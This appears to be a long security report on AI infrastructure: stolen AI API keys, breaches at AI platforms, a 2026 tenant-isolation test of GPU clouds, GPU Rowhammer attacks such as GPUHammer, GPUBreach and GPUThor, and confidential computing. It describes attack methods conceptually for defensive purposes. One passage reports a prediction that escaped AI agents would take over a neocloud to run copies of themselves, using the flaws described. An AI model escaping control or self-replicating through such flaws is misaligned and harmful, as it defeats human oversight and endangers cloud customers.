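Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* describes two cases that Wiz investigated, both involving stolen credentials for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. One credential was used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and the other for about 1.7 million in 13 hours, or 36 a second. The computing was worth about $100,000 at list prices. If the thieves resold it at a tenth of that, they earned about $10,000. At the mining income estimated for ShadowRay, a miner would need between 5,600 and 11,200 hijacked A100s to earn as much in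 the same 43 hours.

Resellers stop making money from a stolen key once its owner notices, so they need a steady supply. The best sources are companies that store keys for many customers.

### The other breaches that month

On October 30, Wiz listed at least nine AI developer platforms that had security incidents that month, which it called "Black October". The list included Fireworks; Lightning AI, a platform for building and training models; and Zeabur, Northflank, Opencode and Warp, which developers use to write or host software. According to Tom's Hardware, Wiz found that the public reports all described attackers searching for stored environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, and especially for those that gave access to AI.

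Nvidia had a related problem at Brev, its service for setting up GPU machines in the cloud. Unauthorized activity there lasted from October 4 to October 20 and may have exposed the SSH keys Brev created to access customers' virtual machines. Someone with a machine's key might have been able to take it over, depending on its other protections. Nvidia replaced the keys, updated customers' machines and reported no evidence of misuse. It did not say how the intruders got in or whether they had reached customers' data.

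All of these companies hold other people's credentials, and that shared weakness is enough to explain the overlap in dates. The overlap does not show that one group was responsible. After an earlier breach in 2026 at Braintrust, whose software tests AI applications, Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse". He thought Braintrust had probably stored AI keys for Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion, Stripe and others.

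### One poisoned package, many keys

Attackers can also collect keys from thousands of companies without breaking into each one. In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, the gateway program that many attackers on Wiz's decoy servers also targeted. Companies install LiteLLM from a public index, often with scripts that automatically fetch the newest version.

Attackers can steal many credentials at once because each gateway holds several keys. If 1,000 companies installed a poisoned version and each had keys for five services, the attacker would get 5,000 AI credentials, plus any database passwords and cloud keys on the same machines. The fake "torchtriton" package of 2022 worked in a similar way, but the market for AI keys was much smaller then.

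Without a poisoned package, attackers have to target each gateway separately. Microsoft (2026) described attackers doing this in August. They searched each gateway's settings for words such as "token" and "password" and sent the matches to their own server. They tried three programs for sending the data, in case the victim had blocked one.

Operators can protect against a poisoned package by installing only exact versions that someone has checked and by waiting some days before taking a new release, so that others have time to find any malicious code. The limits on outgoing connections that cut off miners also help, because malicious code that tries three sending programs still cannot reach a blocked destination.

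### Making a stolen credential less useful

**Short-lived keys.** An ordinary key works until somebody cancels it. A program can instead prove its identity to a token service each time it starts, for example by showing which server it is running on. The service issues a token that expires after perhaps an hour, and the program requests another before then. Some of the credentials in Cursor's traces were probably many months old and still worked. If they had been hour-long tokens, the traces would have contained nothing usable. However, an intruder who is still on the machine can request new tokens just as the program does.

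A key should give access only to what its holder needs, and work only from the holder's own network addresses. Keys for AI services should also have a spending limit, which would have stopped a $100,000 bill early. After a leak in 2024, Hugging Face removed tokens shared by whole organizations, so that it could trace token use, and planned to replace its broad tokens with narrow ones, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

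A narrow key was not enough to protect Cursor. The key Fireworks held could only read one storage area, but that area contained other credentials. Someone therefore also has to search shared data for secrets before a supplier gets it.

Replacing stolen credentials quickly matters most in the first hours. If Fireworks had disabled every affected credential on October 6, the access to Uber's data on October 7 would have failed. Cursor revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials after its monitoring detected the attackers' activity, but they already had the credential that let them publish to the marketplace. Replacement therefore includes every credential that the stolen one could have revealed.

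Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026), instructions from a web hosting company that had a similar breach in November, gives an idea of the work involved. Each customer had to:

1. find every credential stored with Acquia,
2. issue a new one,
3. delete the old one permanently, because disabling it was not enough,
4. have the issuer of any private certificate revoke the old certificate,
5. read the access logs of every service concerned, going back to November 19.

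For a company with hundreds of keys and no list of them, this can take weeks. David recommends finding out in advance where the keys are and practicing how to cut off a supplier.

**Development and production should be separate.** Developers need freedom to install and try things, so their machines tend to be easier to break into than the systems that serve customers. That is tolerable if the machines hold only test data and have no route to anything else. The October 24 intruder started on Fireworks' development machines and reached customer data, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. The two sides also need different credentials, since an intruder can use a shared password to get around any network barrier.

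**Limits on supplier access.** Uber, Notion and Cursor could not have prevented the break-ins at Fireworks, but they could limit how much data was there to steal. Old traces and chat transcripts can be deleted once the supplier has finished with them. Alerts on a supplier's account need to trigger on unusual volumes or addresses, because the login will look normal. Customers also need to check a supplier's promise not to keep data. HeadTopics reported that Notion is now examining whether its other AI suppliers keep as little as they should.

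Fireworks' customers had probably never dealt with the cloud provider that hosted its development machines, and smaller GPU clouds often isolate their tenants poorly. A customer can ask a supplier for a list of its own suppliers and require in the contract that the customer's data stay off their machines, but will usually have to take the supplier's word that it does.

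## A security test of 25 GPU clouds in 2026

Someone renting GPUs can't easily tell how well the provider separates its customers from one another. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested this on 32 clusters at 25 providers from April to July 2026. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, published on August 30, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) report that they could see other customers' information at some providers and run commands on another customer's system at one.

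### How the test worked

The security checks are part of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's rating system for GPU clouds. The providers supplied the clusters, and SemiAnalysis audited them for free. The testers logged in as customers, compared the installed software with published lists of safe versions, and checked how each provider had set up its networks, storage and monitoring. They also interviewed providers and their customers about things a tenant cannot see, such as how the provider reinstalls servers.

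The testers looked only for flaws that had already been described publicly, some of them more than three years earlier. In most cases they could check for a flaw by reading a version number or a setting. To show a provider what a flaw could do, they built a working demonstration, mostly by hand or with open models, because the leading closed models kept refusing to help.

SemiAnalysis told each provider what it had found, how to reproduce it and how to fix it, and allowed 90 days before publishing. No deadline ran out. Either the provider confirmed the fix in writing or the testers checked it themselves. When a provider ignored or disputed the findings, SemiAnalysis told the provider's investors and its current and prospective customers about them.

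The article's title refers to "most neoclouds", but Nanos and colleagues do not say how many of the 25 had each fault. They write "at least one", "multiple" or "quite a few", so it is unclear whether, for example, two providers or fifteen had an open management network. They also do not name most of the providers, which makes the findings hard to use when choosing where to rent.

The sample could be biased in either direction. Providers knew they were being rated and chose which machines to hand over. SemiAnalysis sent out its list of criteria before the 2025 round, and *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) describes providers that had just learned of critical flaws from the list and fixed them. Paying customers may therefore get worse security than the testers did. But one provider in 2026 blamed a missing key on the rush to get the test cluster ready, so some faults may never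 have reached a paying customer.

SemiAnalysis also sells research and price data on the companies it rates. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that no client's payments depend on the ratings. Even so, an alarming result brings the firm attention. The findings are more credible because the testers released a free tool that repeats the version checks, and because vCluster, whose software was involved in the worst case, confirmed the account.

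### A shared control plane

The worst case involved the scheduler Kubernetes. A Kubernetes cluster has a control plane, the group of programs that record what should run and assign it to servers. An agent on each server receives these assignments and starts the containers. Anyone who controls the control plane or the agents controls everything on the cluster.

Kubernetes can divide a cluster into namespaces, which are labeled areas for different teams. Namespaces work well inside one company, but some GPU clouds use them to separate unrelated customers. The provider in this case also used the open-source version of vCluster, which gives each tenant what looks like its own control plane. The tenants still shared servers and parts of the real control plane.

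The testers found several faults there, and each one alone looks minor:

- A tenant could list the names other tenants had given their work areas, and details of the physical servers.
- Servers passed from one tenant to another without a fresh installation.
- All the software was more than two years out of date, including the program that manages GPU drivers for the whole cluster.
- The provider had not properly enforced the rule that blocks network connections between tenants unless someone allows them.
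- The agent on every server was reachable at a public internet address.

The list of names identified the testers' neighbors, the missing rule and the public addresses let the testers connect to them, and the old software had flaws they could exploit. The list alone would have done little harm, and the old software would have been hard to attack without a connection. The testers found three ways to take another tenant's credentials and run commands on its system, and built one in an afternoon. The provider then created a second tenant for them to attack instead of a real customer, and they broke into it.

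One of the real customers on that cluster was a well-known company that sells inference on open models, partly through the marketplace OpenRouter. An attacker in the testers' position could have read its users' prompts and possibly changed the answers. Nanos and colleagues note that a coding agent set to run commands without asking would run any commands inserted into an answer. The users would not have known which cloud handled their requests.

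The standard protection is to give each tenant its own servers and its own control plane. Blocking connections between tenants by default and keeping the agents off public addresses would have closed two of the gaps even on the shared cluster. The provider fixed the problem after a few months and several reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following vCluster's recommendations.

### vCluster's reply

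vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) appeared eleven days after the test results. The company agreed with the findings and put the blame on the provider's setup. Its software has two main arrangements. With Shared Nodes, tenants have separate control planes but run on the same servers, which vCluster considers acceptable between departments of one company. With Private Nodes, each tenant also gets its own servers. vCluster's documentation tells anyone selling to outside customers to use Private Nodes.

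That is a fair defense, but the dates weaken it a little. Private Nodes became generally available in August 2025, and the software on the tested cluster was more than two years old, so the provider may well have built its service before the recommended option existed. It could still have given each customer a separate Kubernetes cluster, and it had most of a year to switch to Private Nodes.

vCluster also corrects a common assumption. A separate control plane stops tenants from interfering with each other's settings, but it does nothing about a program that breaks out of its container on a server two tenants share. Private Nodes do not finish the job either, because the operator still has to put each tenant's servers on a separate network. SemiAnalysis had told vCluster about the case before publication, and vCluster helped the provider redesign its service.

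### One key for everyone's monitoring data

Another provider gave its customers a dashboard built with Grafana, a program for drawing charts. The testers' dashboard should have shown only their four servers, but it also showed somebody else's machine.

The provider corrected the display, but the testers then found that tenants' data was separated only on the screen. The dashboard queried a shared database with a key that gave access to every tenant's records. Anyone who took the key from the dashboard could query the database directly and read them all.

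The records covered banks, telecom companies, research institutions and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. They included each GPU's utilization, project names, storage use by directory, and readings from firewalls and network switches. They did not include models or datasets, but project names can reveal what an organization is working on, and information about its firewalls and idle machines would help an attacker. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

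To prevent this, the database itself has to check which tenant is making each request. Each tenant gets a key that gives access only to its own records, and the provider's internal monitoring runs on a separate system. Customers could have found and fixed most of the exposed monitoring tools that Lava found on the internet, but this fault was on the provider's side, and a customer would have had to test the provider's key to notice it.

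### InfiniBand keys left at their defaults

Many clusters use InfiniBand, a technology from supercomputing, for the backend network. InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys, short numbers attached to every packet, while Ethernet gives each customer a virtual network. A server accepts an InfiniBand packet only if the server belongs to the partition identified by the packet's key.

Every InfiniBand network starts with a default partition that contains every device, because the software that manages the network has to reach them all. A device can be a full or limited member of a partition. Two limited members cannot communicate with each other, but a full member can communicate with any member. The safe arrangement is therefore to make each customer's servers limited members of the default partition, so that they can reach only the management software, and full members of the customer's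 own partition.

At one provider, the testers' servers had their own partition but were still full members of the default one. A standard diagnostic program already on the login machine listed 532 endpoints, many belonging to other customers. If all 532 were full members, 532 × 531 / 2 = 141,246 pairs of devices could communicate, compared with 531 pairs, each including the manager, if only the manager were a full member. The provider had also failed to set the key that protects the manager's directory, so the program could read the endpoints' names.

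The testers stopped there. They could see servers, but reading a server's memory over InfiniBand takes another key, which the memory's owner issues. Even so, the fault removed the main barrier between tenants.

At another provider, both isolation and normal operation failed on the InfiniBand network. The testers' four servers could find 80 devices on it but couldn't reach each other. The provider also had a single key that gave administrator access to every server in the cluster, so anyone who stole it could have accessed them all.

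Some of this evidence is probably older than the 2026 test. In April, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) had named two providers with misconfigured keys: FPT Smart Cloud in Vietnam, tested in November 2025, and Ori, which has GPUs in London and Dallas. One provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or soften the sentence about visible endpoints, saying engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

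Oracle, whose cloud rents out whole servers on InfiniBand, has described how it protects them from tenants with full administrator rights:

- Customers' servers are limited members of the default partition.
- Each device has its own management key, which changes daily, so a tenant cannot reconfigure the network.
- Network adapters accept only firmware with a valid signature.
- The factory records the identity number of every device, and Oracle gives the network manager a map of what should be connected where. The manager shuts off any port where the wrong device appears.

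The map deals with impersonation. According to Nvidia's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, devices have fixed identity numbers, which makes impersonation nearly impossible. But Oracle found that a customer with administrator rights can change the number. Oracle's account is safer to plan around because Oracle is an operator and tested the equipment with hostile tenants in mind. Nvidia still recommends the same kind of map.

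Oracle also found little public guidance for operators in its position. It worked with its hardware supplier and joined the InfiniBand trade association to get the full specifications. Neoclouds with a handful of network engineers are unlikely to do that, so it is not surprising that some leave a default setting in place.

Ethernet networks had simpler faults. Some providers had no virtual networks on the frontend and relied on firewalls alone. Some storage servers did not properly check which customer a volume belonged to, and some storage was on a network that customers could reach by bypassing their virtual network. Providers can fix all of these faults by giving each customer a separate virtual network and checking permissions on the storage itself.

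### Management networks and the computer in the network card

Nanos and colleagues saw other customers' information in several ways, including through server management networks left open to tenants. They don't say how often they found this fault, but it is serious even if rare, because the BMCs on that network control the servers.

Providers can prevent this by isolating the BMC from both the server's operating system and other BMCs. CoreWeave, the largest specialist neocloud, disables the two connections between a server's operating system and its BMC, according to *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for SemiAnalysis's 2025 ratings. Its BMCs can communicate with the company's control system but not with each other, so an attacker who takes over one cannot move on to another. Very large customers can access their own servers' BMCs through a monitored gateway.

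DPUs have a similar weakness. They can enforce tenant isolation only if the tenant cannot reach the small computer inside the card. According to NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the manual for its BlueField cards, DPUs ship in a mode that trusts the administrator of the server they sit in. That is reasonable in a company's own data center, but in a cloud that rents out whole servers, the administrator is the customer.

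In this default mode, the server has a private link to the card's processor, which enforces isolation. A tenant who can use the link may be able to change the rules that confine them. According to the manual, the server's administrator can also turn off that processor by switching the card to work as a plain network adapter, unless the operator has locked the setting. The testers looked for the private link at only a handful of providers and found it on at least one server.

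Changes to the network card's own software also remain after the customer leaves, because reinstalling the server does not replace that software. The next tenant could get a freshly installed server with a tampered network card.

Nvidia offers a stricter setting called zero-trust mode, which disables the link and stops the server from rewriting the card's firmware. A tenant cannot turn the mode off from the server, because only the card's own system or its management controller can do so. Nanos and colleagues recommend using this mode and reinstalling the card's software between customers. A provider that followed Patel and Nishball's advice to leave out DPUs avoids this problem but relies on its switches alone.

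### NVIDIAScape and the value of a second wall

Containers cannot use a GPU on their own, because the driver belongs to the server's operating system. When a container starts, Nvidia's Container Toolkit runs a small program with full administrator rights on the server to connect the container to the GPU.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this program, now CVE-2025-23266, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The program took some of its settings from the container, so whoever built the container could include a setting that made the program load their own code. That code then ran as administrator on the server, outside the container. Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest on May 17, 2025, and Nvidia published a fix on July 15 that stops such settings from reaching the privileged program.

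EGI, a federation of European research computing centers, gave its members until July 24, 2025 to install the fix, apply a workaround or remove the software (*NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability*, 2025). The SemiAnalysis test began more than eight months after that deadline, and the flaw still worked at multiple providers. That is a poor record for a flaw with a name, a public demonstration and a severity of 9.0. But there is little evidence that criminals have used it. The flaw's public catalog record, MITRE (2025), shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after the fix came out.

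What an attacker gets from the flaw depends on what surrounds the container:

| How the provider separates tenants | What an escaped program controls | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared server | The whole server | Every tenant on it |
| A virtual machine around each tenant's containers | That virtual machine | Only the tenant who escaped, unless the virtual machine also has a flaw |
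| One tenant per server | The whole server | Only the tenant who escaped, if the provider cleans the server before the next one |

At several providers, the testers escaped from the container and gained administrator access to a virtual machine that held only their own work. The flaw was just as severe there, but an attacker would have needed a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machines, to reach other customers.

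The testers did not try to break out of those virtual machines, so the test does not show how strong this second barrier was. Elsewhere in the article, Nanos and colleagues say they have broken out of virtual machines on shared servers, but they describe no such case. A virtual machine also does not protect against attacks through the GPU hardware itself. Wiz advises assuming that every container has a flaw and putting at least one stronger barrier around it.

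Hedgehog, which sells software that separates tenants in the network, argues in *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* that virtual machines do not suit GPU clusters, because getting full GPU speed means switching off a hardware feature that keeps the machines' memory apart. It considers the network the strongest boundary left. But Nebius and Crusoe, two highly rated neoclouds, run GPU customers in virtual machines, and in the test the virtual machine contained the escape. The InfiniBand faults were also failures of separation in the network, so moving the boundary there does not remove human error. Hedgehog is more convincing when it says that software should generate the switch settings, since people setting dozens of switches by hand will eventually get one wrong.

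Hedgehog also estimates that its approach would cut the share of a cluster exposed in a serious incident from 72% to 4%, a reduction it values at $7 million a year for a 1,024-GPU cluster. Both estimates come from Hedgehog's own model, and the SemiAnalysis test cannot confirm them because it did not measure how often incidents happen.

### Late patching

Other software was out of date too. One provider rated Bronze, the lowest grade that SemiAnalysis still recommends, failed all four version checks shown for it, which covered Nvidia's CUDA software, two container programs and the network card's firmware. Its version of Docker, one of the container programs, had a flaw that could let a malicious container run code as administrator on the server. Even Microsoft's Azure, rated Gold, had an Nvidia driver below the minimum version, though the container software on its Kubernetes service was up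 to date.

Only a handful of the tested providers automatically monitored security notices. Most of the others patched on a fixed schedule, monthly or slower. With monthly patching, a flaw stays open for about 15 days on average after the fix appears, and up to 30. The testers needed one afternoon to turn public descriptions into a working attack on the shared Kubernetes cluster.

Operators have reason to delay updating a GPU driver, because the update takes the server out of service and can stop a training job across the whole cluster. To avoid this, CoreWeave's update system monitors the scheduler and updates a server only after its jobs have finished. Nvidia also tells providers enrolled in one of its programs about flaws before they become public, so that the providers can prepare. Nanos and colleagues urge neoclouds to join the program.

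The contract determines who has to patch. Lambda installs current firmware before it hands over a private cluster, but the customer maintains the operating system from then on. A customer who assumes the provider does this will unknowingly run old software.

AI may make patching more urgent. Nanos and colleagues expected the number of published flaws to jump as models got better at finding them. They saw no clear change for five programs that they use in every test, including the GPU driver and Kubernetes. They did see a surge for Nvidia's and AMD's wider AI software, but more people using and changing that software could explain it. Even if models aren't behind the surge, attackers can now use them to write an attack from a public description of a flaw, so the days between a fix's release and its installation have become more dangerous.

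### CoreWeave's defenses, and what they cost

CoreWeave once had the same weakness as the provider in the vCluster case. Its early service, now called CoreWeave Classic, gave each customer a namespace on a shared Kubernetes cluster and used vCluster with Shared Nodes. SemiAnalysis criticized that design in March 2025. By then CoreWeave had built a replacement. vCluster says this took years and a large team.

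Today CoreWeave puts one customer on each server. According to a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, customers can attack their own machine as much as they like, and the company starts it over the network from a clean copy before anyone else gets it. CoreWeave says that a DPU in every server enforces the boundary between tenants and that the company encrypts customers' data in storage and in transit. An outside auditor has checked its security procedures. CoreWeave is still developing a system to verify the firmware of processors, GPUs and DPUs every time a server starts.

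In late 2025 CoreWeave could charge roughly 10% to 15% more per GPU-hour than its direct competitors, a premium that paid for reliability and support as well as these defenses. At the B200 price used earlier, that would come to between $23,000 and $35,000 a day on 1,024 GPUs. Experienced users complained to SemiAnalysis that the restrictions were too tight. Many programs for measuring performance were off by default. The standard Linux tool for running background services was also off, so some users kept services running in terminal windows they left open.

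CoreWeave's reputation rests partly on ratings from the same firm, SemiAnalysis. In September 2026, CoreWeave announced its third Platinum rating in a row, in a press release that called SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX the industry's leading independent benchmark. No other provider has earned a Platinum rating. CoreWeave's defenses are specific enough for a large customer to check.

Providers can also avoid the problem by sharing less equipment between customers. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes clusters built for a single customer, with no shared equipment behind the outer firewall, where the customer can revoke Lambda's own access. This suits large renters, but someone who wants eight GPUs for a weekend will nearly always share a network with other customers.

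### What customers say

In November 2026 Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, said that only one of the neoclouds he had looked at had strong enough safeguards to consider for his customers' work. According to Asianet Newsable, he had spoken to "'top' neoclouds that lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". He said some of them also didn't understand basic physical security.

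Wendell's view is some evidence because he was looking to buy capacity and had no rating to sell, but it is one buyer's impression, and he did not name the companies. Nebius had told shareholders the same month that Databricks chose its cloud after a "rigorous evaluation", but for research and development, which is a less demanding use than handling customers' data. The report does not establish that Nebius is the neocloud Wendell meant.

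Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reports that in September, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had predicted that the next AI agents to escape control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Taking over a whole provider would be much harder than reading another customer's monitoring data. But an agent that can read public descriptions of security flaws would start with the same outdated software and open management networks that SemiAnalysis found.

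Inexperience would account for many of the faults in the test. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud company Civo, said in Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* that some neoclouds have plenty of money but little experience of running cloud services. Civo competes with neoclouds, so he has an interest in saying this, but Patel and Nishball said much the same in 2024.

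The big AI labs protect themselves by renting whole servers and generally giving the provider only read access to their systems. Smaller customers can run SemiAnalysis's free tool, which checks software versions in a few minutes. It can't detect whether the provider reinstalls network cards between tenants or what data the monitoring dashboard's key gives access to, so customers have to ask about those before they sign.

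## Attacks on the GPU itself and the limits of confidential computing

The attackers and testers in the earlier cases got in through passwords, settings and unpatched software. Researchers have also attacked the GPU's own memory and circuits, where software patches may not fix the flaws. These attacks matter most to customers who share a GPU with strangers or do not trust the company that runs it.

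### How tenants share a GPU

A large training job fills whole GPUs, but someone running a small model may need only a fraction of one. Providers can put several tenants on the same chip in three ways:

| Method | How tenants share the chip | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | They take turns, often for 250 milliseconds each | Separate page tables |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Their programs run at the same time | Separate page tables |
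| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Each gets a fixed part of the processors and memory | Partitions in the hardware |

A page table translates the addresses a program uses into real locations in the GPU's memory. Each program's table has no entries for its neighbors' data, so the program cannot address that data. With time slicing and MPS, however, all the tenants' data and page tables sit in the same memory chips.

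MIG is stronger because it puts each tenant's data in a different part of the memory hardware. Nvidia offers it mainly on server GPUs and advertises the separation as complete. Tenants usually still work in containers on one server and share its GPU driver, so one who breaks out of a container can bypass MIG too. Nvidia's vGPU product instead gives each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver.

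### Flipping bits with GPUHammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Reading a row makes the rows beside it leak a little charge. The chip normally compensates by refreshing every row many times a second. Rowhammer is an attack that reads certain rows so often that a cell next to them loses its charge before the next refresh, which flips the bit. This lets an attacker change data without permission to write to it. Researchers described the effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014.

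In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card. They used Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that some clouds also rent out. They searched four of the memory's many banks, or sections, and found eight bits they could flip.

The attack had to spread its reads over at least 17 rows of a memory bank, but no more than about 40. The minimum comes from a defense in the memory that looks for heavily read rows and refreshes their neighbors early, but can track only 16 rows per bank. Most of the rows the attack read were therefore decoys. The maximum comes from the number of reads needed. A bit flipped only after at least 12,300 reads of a neighboring row, and the card could do about 500,000 reads per bank between refreshes.

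The attacker shared the card with a victim through time slicing, found a weak bit in its own memory, and released the piece of memory containing it. A widely used memory manager promptly allocated that piece to the victim's program, and the attacker then hammered the rows beside it.

The victim's program ran image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Changing the top exponent bit of a weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculation.

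One such flip cut the average accuracy of five models from 71% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing among a thousand categories. This was the worst result in 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were usually enough. Two of the four flips tested hit less important bits and did almost nothing. None of the flips could do similar damage to weights stored in 32 bits. The attack is easy to notice because the model suddenly gets nearly everything wrong.

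Nvidia responded by advising customers to turn on error-correcting memory, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. Error correction stores extra check bits with the data and repairs any single wrong bit. On the A6000 it took up about 6.5% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes, and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%, which Lin and colleagues considered acceptable. However, the Toronto group later found two clouds that rented out cards of this family with error correction off by default.

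### From one flipped bit to the whole server

GPUHammer could ruin a neighbor's data but not read it. In 2026 researchers got much further by flipping bits in page tables. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, did so on the same card in three steps:

1. The attacker's program fills the GPU's memory in a pattern that makes the driver put one of the program's own page tables on top of a weak bit.
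2. The program hammers the rows beside it. The flip changes an entry in the table, which now points to a different place in memory.
3. The program gets the driver to put another of its page tables in that place. It can now edit its own page table and reach any location in the GPU's memory.

With this access, they read cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. They also changed a single instruction in Nvidia's mathematics library, which reduced the accuracy of models using the library, in some cases to zero.

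They then took over the server. Nvidia's driver runs with administrator rights and uses some data that the GPU is allowed to write. By corrupting that data, they made the driver write to parts of the server's main memory it should not have touched, and gained full administrator rights. The attack worked even when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, was switched on.

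Two other teams independently published attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that also take over the server, but only when the IOMMU is off. The server's startup settings leave it off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 bounty, and Nvidia said it might update its security notice. Error correction stopped all of these attacks, which may explain why the companies reacted mildly.

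Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then got past error correction as well. They compared the number of flips with the earlier attacks on the A6000, all of which they measured or reported with error correction off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Took over the server with the IOMMU off |
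| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Took over the server with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Took over the server with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Took over the server with error correction on |

Earlier attacks wasted most of their reads because they read the decoy rows about as often as the rows that did the damage. Repeating the useful reads does not work on a GPU, because the chip merges repeated requests for the same data into one. GPUThor avoids this merging by having different groups of threads read different parts of the row. It also reports that the memory's defense acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so the attack could hammer hard most of the time and read only decoy rows at the end of each round.

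With error correction off, taking over a server with an A6000 took about a minute, compared with almost 22 hours for the same attack using GPUHammer's hammering method.

With error correction on, the attack depends on flipping several bits that share the same check bits. The card cannot repair two wrong bits, so it shuts down all its programs, but only after about 10 milliseconds. A program that has prepared its page tables in advance can take over the server in less than one millisecond if the IOMMU is off. Three wrong bits look like a single error, so the card tries to correct it by flipping a fourth bit that was correct, and keeps running. That variant works with the IOMMU on, but the team found only one such triple error in four banks. Finding usable bits took four days, and the attack itself took under two minutes.

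An attacker who only wants to disrupt the card can crash it about once an hour. If each recovery takes around 20 minutes, the card is down for five and a half hours a day. Nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to produce, qualify the card as defective under Nvidia's warranty rules, so a dishonest owner could use GPUThor to get a free replacement.

Nvidia published a security notice on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. The problem had no CVE number when OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites, passed the guidance on to its members. Security teams that rely on scanners to look up CVEs will probably miss it, just as scanners skipped the disputed CVE entry for Ray's missing login.

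GPUThor worked on four cards, all workstation models from Nvidia's Ampere generation. It flipped no bits on the newer workstation cards tested, or on a server card with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the H100, H200, B200 and B300. GPUHammer had also failed on an A100, an older server GPU with HBM. These results are good news for training clusters, but they do not prove that the clusters are safe. Tests on separate HBM chips have produced flips, and newer GPUs correct single errors inside the memory chip, which can hide flips from researchers.

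### PAGE404 and what a neighbor can observe

Tenants on separate MIG partitions do not share memory banks, so a Rowhammer attacker cannot reach a neighbor's data directly. But an attacker may still learn something through a side channel, by observing how the neighbor's work affects shared parts of the machine. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) demonstrated a side channel across MIG partitions on the GH200, an Nvidia module that joins a processor and a GPU closely enough for the GPU to read the processor's memory directly.

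The GPU counts how often it reads each region of the CPU's memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory to speed up access. MIG divides up the GPU's memory and processors, but all partitions share the counters and the driver. A spy can check whether a neighbor has taken over one of its counters, or measure how long the driver takes to move a page. The move takes longer when the driver is busy with the neighbor's requests.

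The spy could tell from the delays which of 20 small language models a neighbor was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. They also estimated the combined length of a prompt and its answer to within about five tokens (pieces of words) on average, but only for one small model that handled one prompt at a time. The spy could also identify ordinary programs running on the processor when the neighbor was not using the GPU. The spy did not recover any prompt text or model weights.

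Two cooperating programs can also use the counters to send messages between partitions, at about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. This would help an attacker who has already got a malicious package into a victim's partition but cannot send data out over the network. At that speed, a 256-bit encryption key takes 0.03 seconds to send, while the two-terabyte model used as an example earlier would take about 60 years.

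Nvidia acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, saying that the leak was coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the GPU and other chips. The researchers replied, correctly, that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. The leak also contradicts Nvidia's description of MIG as complete isolation. But Nvidia has a point that the spy learns little. The result would matter mainly to tenants that want to hide which model they run.

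A future chip could give each partition its own counters, but the shared driver would still cause delays. vGPU would separate the drivers, but Nvidia does not offer it for the GH200's type of processor. Customers who can't accept the leak need a GPU to themselves.

### How confidential computing works

Having a whole GPU does not protect a customer from the operator, whose administrators can normally read anything on the server. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. Nvidia first offered it on GPUs with the H100 generation, and it works only together with a similar feature in Intel's or AMD's processors. Nvidia has published few details, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the system by watching its software at work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe roughly this sequence:

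1. The server's processor creates a protected virtual machine for the customer and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator cannot get.
2. The GPU starts up and checks the signature on each piece of its firmware before running it, so altered firmware does not run.
3. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a secret. They derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic.
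4. The GPU blocks the rest of the server from a protected region of its memory and from nearly all of its control settings.
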